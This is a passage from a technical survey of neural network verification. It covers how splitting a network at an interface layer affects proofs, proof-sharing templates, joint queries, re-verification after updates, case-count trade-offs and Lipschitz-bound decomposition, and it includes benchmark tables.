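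Even an unsuccessful run gives an upper limit on the share of inputs that can violate the property, because every violation must lie in the shrunken input box. In over 75% of the tests on ACAS Xu networks, this limit was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's.

Later work has reduced the dependence on linear programs. INVPROP, described earlier, uses gradient ascent on a GPU instead. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses only matrix operations to shrink the input set repeatedly until it encloses only the unsafe inputs, and does this within branch and bound.

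### Training the suffix to tolerate spurious points

Refinement leaves the network unchanged and shrinks the interface set until it fits inside the safe preimage. Developers who are still training the network can instead enlarge the safe preimage until it covers the spurious points. Robustness at hidden layers often has much room for improvement. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks trained to withstand attacks on their inputs remained highly vulnerable to small changes in their hidden activations.

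Balunović and Vechev published COLT, a training method of this kind, in 2020. It encloses the prefix's outputs in a zonotope, searches the zonotope for activations that the suffix misclassifies, and trains the suffix to classify them correctly. These activations are called latent adversarial examples, and many of them may be spurious. Training starts with the whole network as the suffix and moves the cut forward in stages. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues point out that COLT never trains the prefix to have tight bounds, because no gradient passes from the latent examples back to the zonotope. COLT therefore needs a computationally intensive mixed-integer program for certification, and training a four-layer network takes almost two days.

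TAPS trains the prefix and suffix together. It propagates a box to the cut and searches the box for the worst activation for each wrong label. When a neuron's value in that activation is near one end of its interval, the gradient passes to that end, so training also moves the bound. For the interval [0, 4], a value of 0 passes its full gradient to the lower bound, a value of 1 passes half, and a value of 2 passes nothing to either bound. Training thus makes the suffix more tolerant of spurious points and reduces how many the prefix produces.

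The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right label under every allowed change. Training with interval bounds alone is TAPS without a suffix. SABR propagates a small box around an adversarial input through the whole network, and STAPS combines SABR with TAPS.

| Training method | Accuracy / certified accuracy, changes up to 2/255 | Accuracy / certified accuracy, changes up to 8/255 |
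|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
| COLT | 78.4% / 60.5% | 51.7% / 27.5% |
| TAPS | 75.09% / 61.56% | 49.76% / 35.10% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% |

On the larger changes, TAPS clearly beats COLT but performs almost the same as interval bounds alone. SABR does better than TAPS in all four figures, so training around a cut has no clear advantage here. The figures also don't show how often a split proof would succeed, because Mao and colleagues certified the networks with MN-BAB, a complete branch-and-bound verifier, and did not test proofs divided at the training cut.

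Training on latent adversarial examples alone is not enough to make a network easy to certify. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, a network trained this way withstood attacks on 94.5% of the images tested, but MN-BAB certified only 17.5% and took 817 seconds on average. The evaluation covered only part of the test set because it reached its two-day limit. When the training objective also included interval bounds over the whole network, certified accuracy was 93.62% and the average time was 6.9 seconds. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) suggests a reason. When the over-approximation is loose, strong latent examples are easy to find far from its boundary, so training on them doesn't necessarily tighten the approximation.

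The best cut for training depends on the size of the allowed changes. With changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy kept rising as the suffix grew to include several ReLU layers, although only MN-BAB could prove the additional cases. With changes of up to 8/255, a suffix with one ReLU layer worked best.

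## Using one interface for many proofs

Most of the interface sets described so far serve a single proof, but a suffix proof can be reused because it doesn't depend on the input region. Once a verifier has proved that the suffix satisfies the output property on an interface set I, it can prove the same property for another input region by showing that the prefix maps that region into I.

In the running example, the suffix is safe on the box [0.5, 3.5] × [0.5, 3.5]. This box contains the activations of every input with |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1.5, though not those of the whole input square. The prefix therefore maps two disjoint input squares of half-width 0.25, centered at (0.5, 0.5) and (-0.5, 0.5), into the box, so one suffix proof covers both.

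### Building and matching templates

Fischer and colleagues call a stored interface set with a finished suffix proof a template. They build on the experiment described earlier, in which the box for an image with small changes to every pixel often contained the box for the same image with an arbitrary 2 × 2 patch. Neither input region contains the other, because the patch can change its four pixels completely but no others. A larger template matches more regions but is harder to prove. Raising the change to every pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the share of contained patches after five layers by about four percentage points, to 86.6%, but reduced the share of test images for which the verifier could prove robustness from 89.7% to 81.4%.

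Patch robustness suits this method because a 2 × 2 patch has 729 possible positions in an MNIST image, and each needs its own proof. For each image, the algorithm starts from the largest change to every pixel that DeepZ can prove safe. It takes the bounding box of the resulting zonotope at the chosen layer and creates a template by rescaling that box to the largest size on which the suffix proof succeeds. For each patch position, DeepZ then propagates a zonotope to the same layer. If the zonotope's bounding box fits inside the template, the proof for that position is complete; otherwise, DeepZ continues propagating the zonotope to the output.

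A failed match wastes a little time but loses no precision, because the verifier continues with the zonotope and not with a box.

On an MNIST network with seven layers of 200 neurons, one template at each of layers 2 and 3 matched 94.1% of patches and cut the average time per image from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Using four templates per layer, one for each quarter of the image, matched 95.0% but took 3.49 seconds, longer than using no templates. With a single template, the speed-up was 1.08 at layer 1, 1.83 at layer 2 and 1.49 at layer 4, because templates at early layers match too rarely and those at late layers leave little of the network to skip. Across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the speed-ups for 2 × 2 patches were between 1.2 and 2.

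The gains were larger for geometric changes. To prove robustness to small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness, the verifier divides the range of changes into pieces. With four pieces, it proved robustness for 73% of images, and one template reduced the time from 3.06 to 1.87 seconds. With a finer division, it proved robustness for 95% of images, and the template reduced the time from 38.5 to 13.4 seconds, a speed-up of 2.9 times. For rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction, the pieces differ more from one another. Three templates matched 58.5% of these pieces, while one matched 38.0%, and using three was also faster.

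Each of these templates works only for the image it was built for. Fischer and colleagues also built templates offline from training images and used them on new ones, to prove robustness when every pixel may change slightly. They grouped similar training images, enclosed each group's activations in a box and tried to verify the remaining layers on that box with a mixed-integer program. They then merged and enlarged the boxes as long as the proofs succeeded. With up to 25 boxes per digit at each of two layers, 60.6% of new images matched a template, and the time for the whole MNIST test set fell from 292 to 241 seconds. Cutting unsafe corners off the boxes with half-spaces raised the match rate to 65.2%, but checking the extra inequalities slowed matching enough to cancel out the gain.

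### The break-even count

Let G be the time needed to build a template, c the time to compare one region with it, s the time to verify the suffix for one region, and ρ the share of regions that match. The prefix takes the same time with or without the template. Every region needs the comparison, and a share ρ of them skip the suffix, so the average saving per region is ρs - c. The template has paid for itself after

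G / (ρs - c)

regions. If ρs is no larger than c, it never does.

Suppose each of seven layers takes 1 millisecond, building a template takes as long as 20 complete runs (140 milliseconds), and a comparison takes 0.05 milliseconds. A match at layer 2 skips the remaining five layers, so a template there that matches 94% of regions saves an average of 0.94 × 5 - 0.05 = 4.65 milliseconds per region and recovers its building time after 31 regions. With a match rate of 34%, it takes 85 regions. A template at layer 6 that matches 94% of regions takes 158, because a match skips only one layer.

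The same calculation makes offline templates seem much less worthwhile. In the MNIST experiment, they saved 51 seconds over 10,000 test images, or about 5 milliseconds per image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that generating such templates takes multiple hours. At that rate, a verifier would have to process about 700,000 images to make up for each hour of template generation. That could make sense for a verifier that runs continuously on new inputs, but not for evaluating a network once on a test set.

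### When templates fail

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain why some networks don't benefit from sharing proofs. A neuron that is unstable for one input region is also unstable in any template that covers that region. If ten regions each have five unstable neurons and share none of them, a template for all ten therefore has at least 50. Each unstable neuron adds relaxation error to the suffix proof, which may then fail even if it would succeed for every region separately.

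To measure this, Das and colleagues count the jointly stable neurons, those that are stable in at least a given share of the regions. In networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, as the required share rose, the first layer's count usually fell quickly, and templates there matched few regions. Later layers had more jointly stable neurons and more matches. Networks trained for provable robustness generally had more matches than those trained normally or against attacks.

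Joint stability does not guarantee a match, however. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained and adversarially trained networks had many jointly stable neurons in early layers but few matches. A neuron can be active throughout two regions and still have intervals as different as [1, 2] in one and [8, 9] in the other, and a template that covers both may be too wide to verify.

Their tool, FastCert, determines for each image whether templates are worth using. It tries one, two and four templates at each candidate layer and estimates the match rate ρ on 200 sample regions. It uses a template set only if ρ is at least (G/r + c)/s, where r is the number of regions to verify. This threshold comes from solving the break-even formula for ρ.

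The table compares FastCert with a fixed policy that always uses one template at each of layers 2 and 3. The regions come from Calzone, a tool that proves robustness to arbitrary changes in any three pixels by checking larger groups of pixels at once. Each image had up to 75,000 regions, and the verifier was DeepZ. A speed-up below 1 means templates made verification slower.

| Network | Matched: fixed policy | Matched: FastCert | Speed-up: fixed policy | Speed-up: FastCert |
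|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, provably trained against patches | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, trained normally | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| MNIST, trained against attacks | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, large, provably trained against patches | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against attacks | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, trained normally | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

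FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average. Much of its value comes from avoiding slowdowns. In the last row, for example, sampling took about 1% of the time and showed that templates would not help. A high match rate doesn't guarantee a large speed-up. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, FastCert matched 84.5% of regions but achieved a speed-up of only 1.08, probably because the convolutional layers before the templates take most of the time.

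### Several inputs in one query

Templates have so far mostly helped incomplete verifiers, which are already fast. BaVerLy, a tool by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, shares suffix proofs in a complete verifier. It takes a set of images with the same label and determines for each one whether small changes can alter the classification. It groups similar images and searches the suffix once for each group, rather than storing a template for later use.

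BaVerLy first computes a box at the cut for each image in the group. A single box around all of them would add many activations that belong to none of the images, so the mixed-integer program requires the activations to lie in at least one of the separate boxes. Each image j gets a 0/1 variable I_j, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. If image j has the interval [l_j, u_j] for a neuron h, and M is the largest upper bound for that neuron in the group, the program includes

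h ≥ l_j·I_j and h ≤ u_j·I_j + M·(1 - I_j).

When I_j = 1, these inequalities restrict h to image j's interval. When I_j = 0, they only require h to lie between 0 and M, which is always true for the ReLU outputs in these boxes.

If the program has no solution that gives a wrong label, every image in the group is robust. If it has one, the variable that equals 1 identifies the image whose box contains the failing activations. These activations may be spurious, so BaVerLy verifies that image separately on the whole network, reusing the bounds it already computed for the prefix. It then sets the image's variable to 0 and continues with the rest of the group.

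The running example illustrates this if we treat the halves of the input square with x2 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 0 as two inputs. As shown earlier, y ≤ 1.5 holds on both of their boxes, [1, 4] × [0, 3] and [0, 3] × [1, 4], so the joint program finds no violation. For the stricter property y ≤ 1.4, the solver could return the point (4, 3) in the first box, where y = 1.5. BaVerLy would then verify the first half on the whole network and find that y never exceeds 1 there.

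### Choosing the group and the cut

A neuron that is active for one image and inactive for another is unstable in a joint proof covering both. BaVerLy therefore runs every image through the network and groups those whose activation patterns differ in the fewest neurons.

BaVerLy learns which group size to use as it runs. After each group, it computes how many images the joint proof settled per unit of time, excluding the time for separate checks. It keeps an estimated distribution of this rate for each range of sizes, draws a random value from each distribution, and favours the size with the best draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, mostly chooses sizes that have worked well but occasionally tries others. Choosing sizes at random instead made BaVerLy between 1.5 and 4.5 times slower on three networks. That test allowed pixel changes of only 0.00001, much smaller than in the main experiments,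 so the benefit may differ for larger changes.

BaVerLy cuts convolutional networks after the last convolutional layer. For fully connected networks, it tries a cut after each layer on one image and keeps the fastest. The choice can greatly affect the total time. For 50 images of the digit 1 on a network with six hidden layers, the total was 6.2 hours with a cut after layer 3 and 10.7 hours after layer 5.

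The main experiment used 100 images from each of four classes. The table compares BaVerLy with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier it builds on, which checks images one at a time. The hours are totals over the four classes.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | MIPVerify | BaVerLy | Speed-up, by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvMed | 0.03 | 118 hours | 42 hours | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.05 | 8.3 hours | 5.0 hours | 1.4 to 2.4 |
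| MNIST, 5 × 100 neurons | 0.03 | 57 hours | 23 hours | 1.5 to 4.1 |
| MNIST, 6 × 100 neurons | 0.03 | 75 hours | 32 hours | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | 0.001 | 11.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 1.8 to 2.4 |

The average speed-up was 2.3. It tends to be lower when many images are not robust, because each of those needs a separate check. On the network with five hidden layers, BaVerLy was 4.1 times as fast for the digit 1, where 96 of 100 correctly classified images were robust, but only 1.5 times as fast for the digit 2, where 79 of 90 were.

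Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also compare these figures with the 1.21 that offline templates achieved, but the underlying verifiers run at very different speeds. DeepZ needed about 0.03 seconds per MNIST image on a network with five layers of 100 neurons, while MIPVerify needed almost eight minutes on a network of similar size. The extra time settles more cases. On ConvSmall with changes of up to 0.1, BaVerLy found that 69 of 88 images were robust, and DeepZ could prove only 56 of them.

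### After the inputs or the network change

Engineers often widen the input region or fine-tune the network after a proof. If the change affects only one side of the cut, the other side's proof remains valid.

| Change | What the verifier must prove again | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Larger input region | Prefix, for the added inputs | Suffix proof |
| New weights in the prefix | Prefix, for all allowed inputs | Suffix proof |
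| New weights in the suffix | Suffix, on the same interface set | Prefix proof |
| New output property | Suffix, on the same interface set | Prefix proof |

A larger interface set tolerates more change in the prefix but less in the suffix, so its size affects whether the new proof succeeds. In the running example, suppose the limit on x1 rises from 1 to 1.5. The sum h1 + h2 can then reach 7, so the interface set h1 + h2 ≤ 7 still works, but h1 + h2 ≤ 6.5 doesn't. If fine-tuning instead changes the suffix to y = 0.52·(h1 + h2) - 2, y can reach 1.64 on the larger set, which breaks the limit of 1.5, but stays at or below 1.38 on the smaller set.

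Cheng and Yan (2020) work out these rules in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* for a proof that stores a set at every layer. After the input region grows, the verifier computes new sets from the input onwards and can stop as soon as one fits inside the old set at the same layer. In their example, interval arithmetic originally gave a second-layer neuron the range [0, 12]. Widening both inputs from [-1, 1] to [-1, 1.1] raises the upper bound to 12.4, which no longer fits. But an exact solver finds that the neuron never exceeds 6.2 on the wider region. The original bound was loose enough to cover the new inputs, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

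If fine-tuning changes every layer, no old proof remains valid, but the old sets are still good candidates for a new one. The verifier can check in parallel whether each new layer maps the old set before it into the old set after it. If one check fails, the verifier computes a larger set at that layer and propagates it forward until the result fits inside a later old set. In the worst case it never fits, and the whole network may need a new proof.

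Cheng and Yan tested this on a lane-following network in a one-tenth-scale car. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, starting from a box around recorded activations, and enlarged the box when new images fell outside it. Over four cases, re-verification took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time after the box was enlarged. Re-verification after fine-tuning took between 4.19% and 37.52%, but these figures include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computing time was higher. The property still held in every case, so the experiment doesn't show how much time a failed attempt at reuse would waste.

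Other tools reuse parts of the search instead of interface sets. IVAN, from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), speeds up a complete proof for an updated network by reusing case splits that worked for the original. Elsaleh and colleagues keep the network fixed and change the property or the inputs. They reuse conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that an earlier query ruled out. A conflict found for one input region remains valid for any region inside it but not necessarily for a larger one, whereas a suffix proof doesn't depend on the input region.

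## When splitting beats a single encoding

When one proof can be reused for many inputs, splitting can save more work than it takes to find the interface set, even if it would slow down each proof done on its own. For a single property, splitting has to save more work in the search than it adds. Counting cases gives a first idea of when this happens.

### Counting the cases

Suppose u1 neurons are unstable before the cut and u2 after it. A monolithic encoding then has at most

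2^(u1 + u2)

cases. A split proof has to establish the m inequalities that define the interface set, each with its own search of the prefix, and then search the suffix once. If v neurons of the suffix are unstable on the interface set, that makes at most

m·2^u1 + 2^v

cases. The interface set contains every real activation, so a suffix neuron that real inputs turn both on and off stays unstable on it. The extra activations can only add more unstable neurons, so v is at least u2.

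The table uses u1 = u2 = 20 and m = 200, the number of bounds in a box on 100 neurons. The monolithic encoding has 2^40 cases, or about 1.1 × 10^12.

| v | Cases in the prefix | Cases in the suffix | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 × 10^8 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 2.1 × 10^8 | 5,200 times |
| 30 | 2.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^9 | 860 times |
| 35 | 2.1 × 10^8 | 3.4 × 10^10 | 3.5 × 10^10 | 32 times |
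| 40 | 2.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^12 | None |

Dividing the split total by 2^(u1 + u2) shows that splitting reduces the count only if

m/2^u2 + 2^(v - u2)/2^u1 < 1.

So the loose interface set must destabilise fewer than u1 neurons, and m must be smaller than 2^u2. The second condition rules out cuts very close to the output. With only seven unstable neurons after the cut, 2^7 is 128, so 200 searches of the prefix cover more cases than one search of the whole network. Even in the ideal case v = u2, the best cut for 40 unstable neurons has 16 before it and 24 after it. This gives about 30 million cases, compared with 211 million for an even split, because the verifier has to repeat only the prefix search.

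If the box comes from bound propagation, only the 2^v cases of the suffix remain. But a looser box raises v, and each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases. If bound propagation gives v = 31 and the search gives v = 30, the searched box requires fewer cases in total, 1.3 billion against 2.1 billion.

In practice, a verifier counts the neurons that its current bounds leave undecided, so v can also be smaller than u2. Tight bounds at the cut may decide suffix neurons that a quick pass over the whole network leaves undecided. The rolling-horizon windows of Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of unstable neurons this way, although the windows were used to prepare a monolithic proof.

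### Why the counts mislead

A solver rarely visits every case. After each split it recomputes the bounds, which often fixes other neurons or rules out the case altogether. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with a network that has the hidden neurons ReLU(2·x1) and ReLU(x1 - x2), where x1 lies between -1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. If the first neuron is off, x1 is at most 0, so the second is off too, and one decision has settled both. (They add that starting with the second neuron never settles the first. In fact it does when the second is on, because then x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0.)

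Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and up to 2^300 on/off combinations, about 2 × 10^90, yet Reluplex proved a property of one of them in 31 minutes. The formula also doesn't account for the order of the splits, which matters. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses which neuron the verifier Marabou splits next. Compared with Marabou's built-in rules, this reduced the average time on ACAS Xu queries by 5.88% to 56.20%, though training took about two hours for each type of query.

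Pruning tends to help the monolithic encoding more, because decisions in the prefix can fix the states of neurons in the suffix. The L-shaped example has three unstable neurons, ReLU(x), ReLU(-x) and the suffix's ReLU(h2 - h1), so the formula gives at most eight cases. The sign of x determines the states of all three, so a solver finishes after two cases. A split proof with a box must prove four bounds, so the formula gives at most 4 × 4 + 2 = 18 cases. The suffix search starts from the box, which does not relate h1 to h2, so it has to consider both states of its neuron, and the proof still fails.

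The formula therefore gives upper limits for both methods, and their ratio doesn't predict the ratio of running times. The formula is more useful for ruling out bad cuts, such as one with v close to u1 + u2.

### Memory, search and reuse

Cutting can save memory, reduce the search or let several proofs share work, and the evidence for these gains differs a lot.

Memory savings are the best-established gain for large networks, because CoVeNN proved properties of residual networks that its underlying verifiers could not fit on the graphics card. Direct evidence that splitting reduces the search comes only from small networks, in tests of one ACAS Xu property with a 2017 solver and of the binarized networks, where the gain was slight and uneven. Neither result shows that splitting would reduce the search for a current verifier on a network that fits in memory. Reuse has worked repeatedly on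 small and medium-sized image classifiers, through shared templates and BaVerLy's joint queries, but it requires many similar inputs and doesn't help on every network.

### The reach of whole-network verifiers

The memory savings matter only for networks too large for current verifiers to fit in memory. The annual competition gives some indication of what size of network verifiers can handle. According to Kaulen and colleagues, eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 benchmarks. The 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in total. The table shows some of the 2026 networks.

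| Benchmark | Architecture | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Convolutions and max pooling | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |
| cGAN | Image generator joined to a second network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| TLLVerifyBench | Fully connected | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 residual blocks, up to 21 layers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 residual blocks, 19 layers | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
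| Vision transformer | 2 or 3 layers with 3 attention heads | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |

Inclusion in the competition doesn't mean any tool solved the instances. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. The 138 million parameters of VGGNet16 occupy only about 0.55 GB in single precision, and its queries allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. In TLLVerifyBench only two inputs vary, so a verifier can divide the input region finely. The transformers are tiny because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible.

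A verifier uses memory mostly to store bounds. If it bounds each of 10,000 neurons by a linear function of 10,000 others, it stores 100 million coefficients, which take up 400 MB. It needs tables like this for many layers, and often for many cases at once.

The competition scores correct answers, not memory use, so it does not directly record how memory use has changed. In 2026, entrants could choose a machine with a 16 GB graphics card, one with a 24 GB card, or one with 256 GB of ordinary memory and no graphics card. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the 24 GB card and none on the 16 GB card. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks come from the 2022 competition, so these benchmarks have not become deeper in four years.

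*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* reports the available measurements, which put the limit on a 24 GB card between nine and twelve residual blocks. With three convolutions per block, that is between 29 and 38 layers. The competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have up to 21 layers, which is below the limit, although differences in width and image size make the comparison rough.

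The limit will rise as hardware and software improve. If memory use grew in proportion to depth, a card with 80 GB could handle residual networks of about 100 layers without splitting, close to the 110 layers of CoVeNN's largest. But memory use may grow faster than depth. Tool developers are also working to reduce memory use. For example, the 2026 version of nnenum uses less memory for convolutions, and Agate processes fewer cases at once on large networks.

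None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions cutting a network by depth and specifying the activations at the cut. In one NN4Sys benchmark, the original database index used several networks, and the first one's prediction determined which to run next. Verifiers had trouble with this switch, so the designers trained one larger network to replace them all.

### Joining networks to reduce error

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) found in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that putting more into a single verification problem can make proofs succeed. They studied controllers that steer an aircraft or brake a car based on camera images. A generator network replaces the camera, turning the vehicle's state and a few numbers that represent the surroundings into an image for the controller. Combined, the two networks have only a few inputs.

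The verifier has to determine which states the vehicle can reach over many control steps. The baseline method divides the state space into a grid of rectangular cells. For each cell, it computes an interval for the control command, combines the interval with the equations of motion to get a box of next states, and marks every cell that the box touches. The next step starts from the marked cells.

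In effect, the baseline makes two cuts per step. The first represents the command as an interval, which loses the relation between the command and the state that caused it. The second rounds to whole cells, which adds states that the vehicle can't reach. Cai and colleagues remove the first cut by analysing the networks and the equations of motion together, and they round less often by joining two or three steps into one problem.

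The analysis for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second used nnenum on a network with eight fully connected layers. The table gives the number of reachable cells in a 128 × 128 grid.

| | Baseline | One joined step | Two joined steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable after two steps from one cell | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Reachable once the set stops changing | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Computing time | Not reported | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

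The baseline's final set was 175% larger than the set from two joined steps. With a coarser grid, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. But joining the second step took 77 times as much computing time for a set that was 37% smaller.

The braking system shows how repeated rounding can make a proof fail. Each cell is 0.6 metres long and covers a speed range of 0.3 metres per second. A car in the slowest row moves at most 0.015 metres in a step of 0.05 seconds. Any movement into the next cell makes that whole cell reachable, so the computed set advances 0.6 metres per step, as if the car were travelling at 12 metres per second. The computed set eventually reaches the obstacle, however far away the car starts.

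Cai and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for this system, with a 100 × 100 grid and a convolutional controller. Of the 10,000 cells, random simulations showed some to be unsafe, and the verifier tried to prove the others safe. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 steps per second, and the table follows the main text.)

| Control steps per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, one step | Two joined steps | Three joined steps | Undecided after three |
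|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The number of cells proved depends almost entirely on the driving time between two roundings. Joining two steps at 20 per second proves 384 cells, and using one step at 10 per second proves 390. Both cover 0.1 seconds. For 0.2 seconds, the numbers are 2,892 and 2,859. The rounding therefore causes most of the failures.

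Here the larger problem was worth the extra computing time. At 10 steps per second, going from one step to three raised the computing time from 125 to 374 hours and increased the number of proved cells almost fifteenfold. A controller with transformer layers gave nearly the same numbers of proofs, and its computing time rose from 2,631 to 3,609 hours. Cai and colleagues stopped at three steps because the analysis became too slow.

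These problems suit a single encoding because few inputs vary and each cell is small. The proofs also cover only images that the generator can produce, not all real camera images. In the braking system, the four numbers for the surroundings could vary by only 0.01 in either direction.

### A decomposition that loses little

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d. When L is small, small changes to the input can't change the output much. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so researchers look for upper bounds.

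The simplest bound on L multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch any vector. This amounts to cutting the network at every layer with a single number as the interface. In the ten-block chain, where boxes became 1,024 times too wide, the bound gives the correct value, 1, because M stretches every vector by √2 and M/2 undoes this. The bound is loose when layers stretch different directions. For example, a network with two inputs might double x1 and halve x2 in its first layer, apply ReLUs, then halve the first value and double the second in its second layer. The product of the norms is 2 × 2 = 4, but L is 1.

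A method called LipSDP gets tighter bounds by solving one large matrix inequality for the whole network. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, use the fact that each layer in this inequality interacts only with its neighbours. They replace it with a chain of smaller conditions, starting from the identity matrix M_0 = I:

M_i = Λ_i - (1/4)·Λ_i·W_i·M_(i-1)^(-1)·W_i^T·Λ_i.

Here W_i is the weight matrix of layer i, and Λ_i is a diagonal matrix of positive multipliers that the algorithm can choose. For a network with l layers, every M_i has to be positive definite, and the bound on L is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_l^T·W_l·M_(l-1)^(-1).

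With the same multipliers, the chain holds exactly when the large inequality does, so splitting the problem doesn't loosen the bound. Any looseness comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time, based only on the next layer. In the two-layer example, ECLipsE chooses the multipliers 1/2 and 8 and gets the exact answer, 1. ECLipsE-Fast, which computes one multiplier per layer from a formula, uses 1/2 for both neurons and gets 2.87.

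Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on networks with random weights. The table shows times and bounds for networks with 80 neurons per layer and expresses each bound as a fraction of the product of norms. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer.

| Layers | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 s, 0.7652 | 303 s, 0.7648 | 0.05 s, 0.881 | 125 s, 0.878 |
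| 30 | 43 s, 0.738 | Over 15 minutes | 0.06 s, 0.864 | 393 s, 0.861 |
| 100 | 157 s, 0.557 | No result | 0.14 s, 0.751 | No result |

In these tests, the bounds from ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron differed by about 1% at most wherever both methods gave one. For n hidden layers of m neurons, splitting reduces the computation from the order of n^4·m^4 to n·m^4 for ECLipsE and n·m^3 for ECLipsE-Fast. The method therefore helps more with depth than with width. With 50 layers of 300 neurons, ECLipsE took more than half an hour, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds even with 1,000 neurons per layer.

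ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron may both still be far from the true Lipschitz constant. On a 10-layer network with 80 neurons per layer, they gave 0.565 and 0.564, but a third method, CPLip, gave 0.311. If CPLip's bound is right, the relaxation that the first two methods share causes much more error than the decomposition does. CPLip became too slow for larger networks. The trained networks in the study had only three layers, so the results for very deep networks come from random weights.

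These bounds hold for all possible inputs, which makes them loose for a small region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) adds information about the region. For example, a ReLU that is on throughout the region has a slope of exactly 1 there. The algorithm passes this information from layer to layer, and the computation required still grows linearly with depth. On very small regions, the bounds come close to the norm of the network's derivative at the centre.

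This decomposition works well partly because it passes a whole matrix across each cut. Like a box with difference and sum constraints, the matrix records how directions combine, and its number of entries grows with the square of the layer's width. An earlier method sped up LipSDP by cutting the network into groups of layers and multiplying their separate bounds, which passes only one number across each cut. On networks with 100 layers, Xu and Sivaranjani found ECLipsE more accurate and efficient than this earlier method for all the group sizes they tried.

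### Choosing between them

It makes sense to start with the whole network, because a quick attempt may prove the property and make splitting the network unnecessary. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, in the 2026 competition to measure how well basic methods perform. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, without splitting into cases. It finished ninth of 13.

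If the verifier runs out of memory, it is better to cut the network into as few parts as the hardware allows. If memory suffices but the search takes too long, the user can compute a box at a possible cut, propagate it through the suffix and count the unstable neurons. Cutting is worth trying if v is far below u1 + u2 and m is far below 2^u2. If v is close to u1 + u2, overlapping windows or splitting the inputs are more promising.

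Splitting is also better when many similar inputs can share the suffix proof, or when engineers expect to change only one side of the cut. When few inputs vary and the layer at the cut is wide, as in the image-based controllers, a single encoding is usually better because the activations depend on one another in ways that a box can't represent. A single encoding is also better if the property may be false, because its counterexamples are real inputs, while those from a suffix proof may be spurious.
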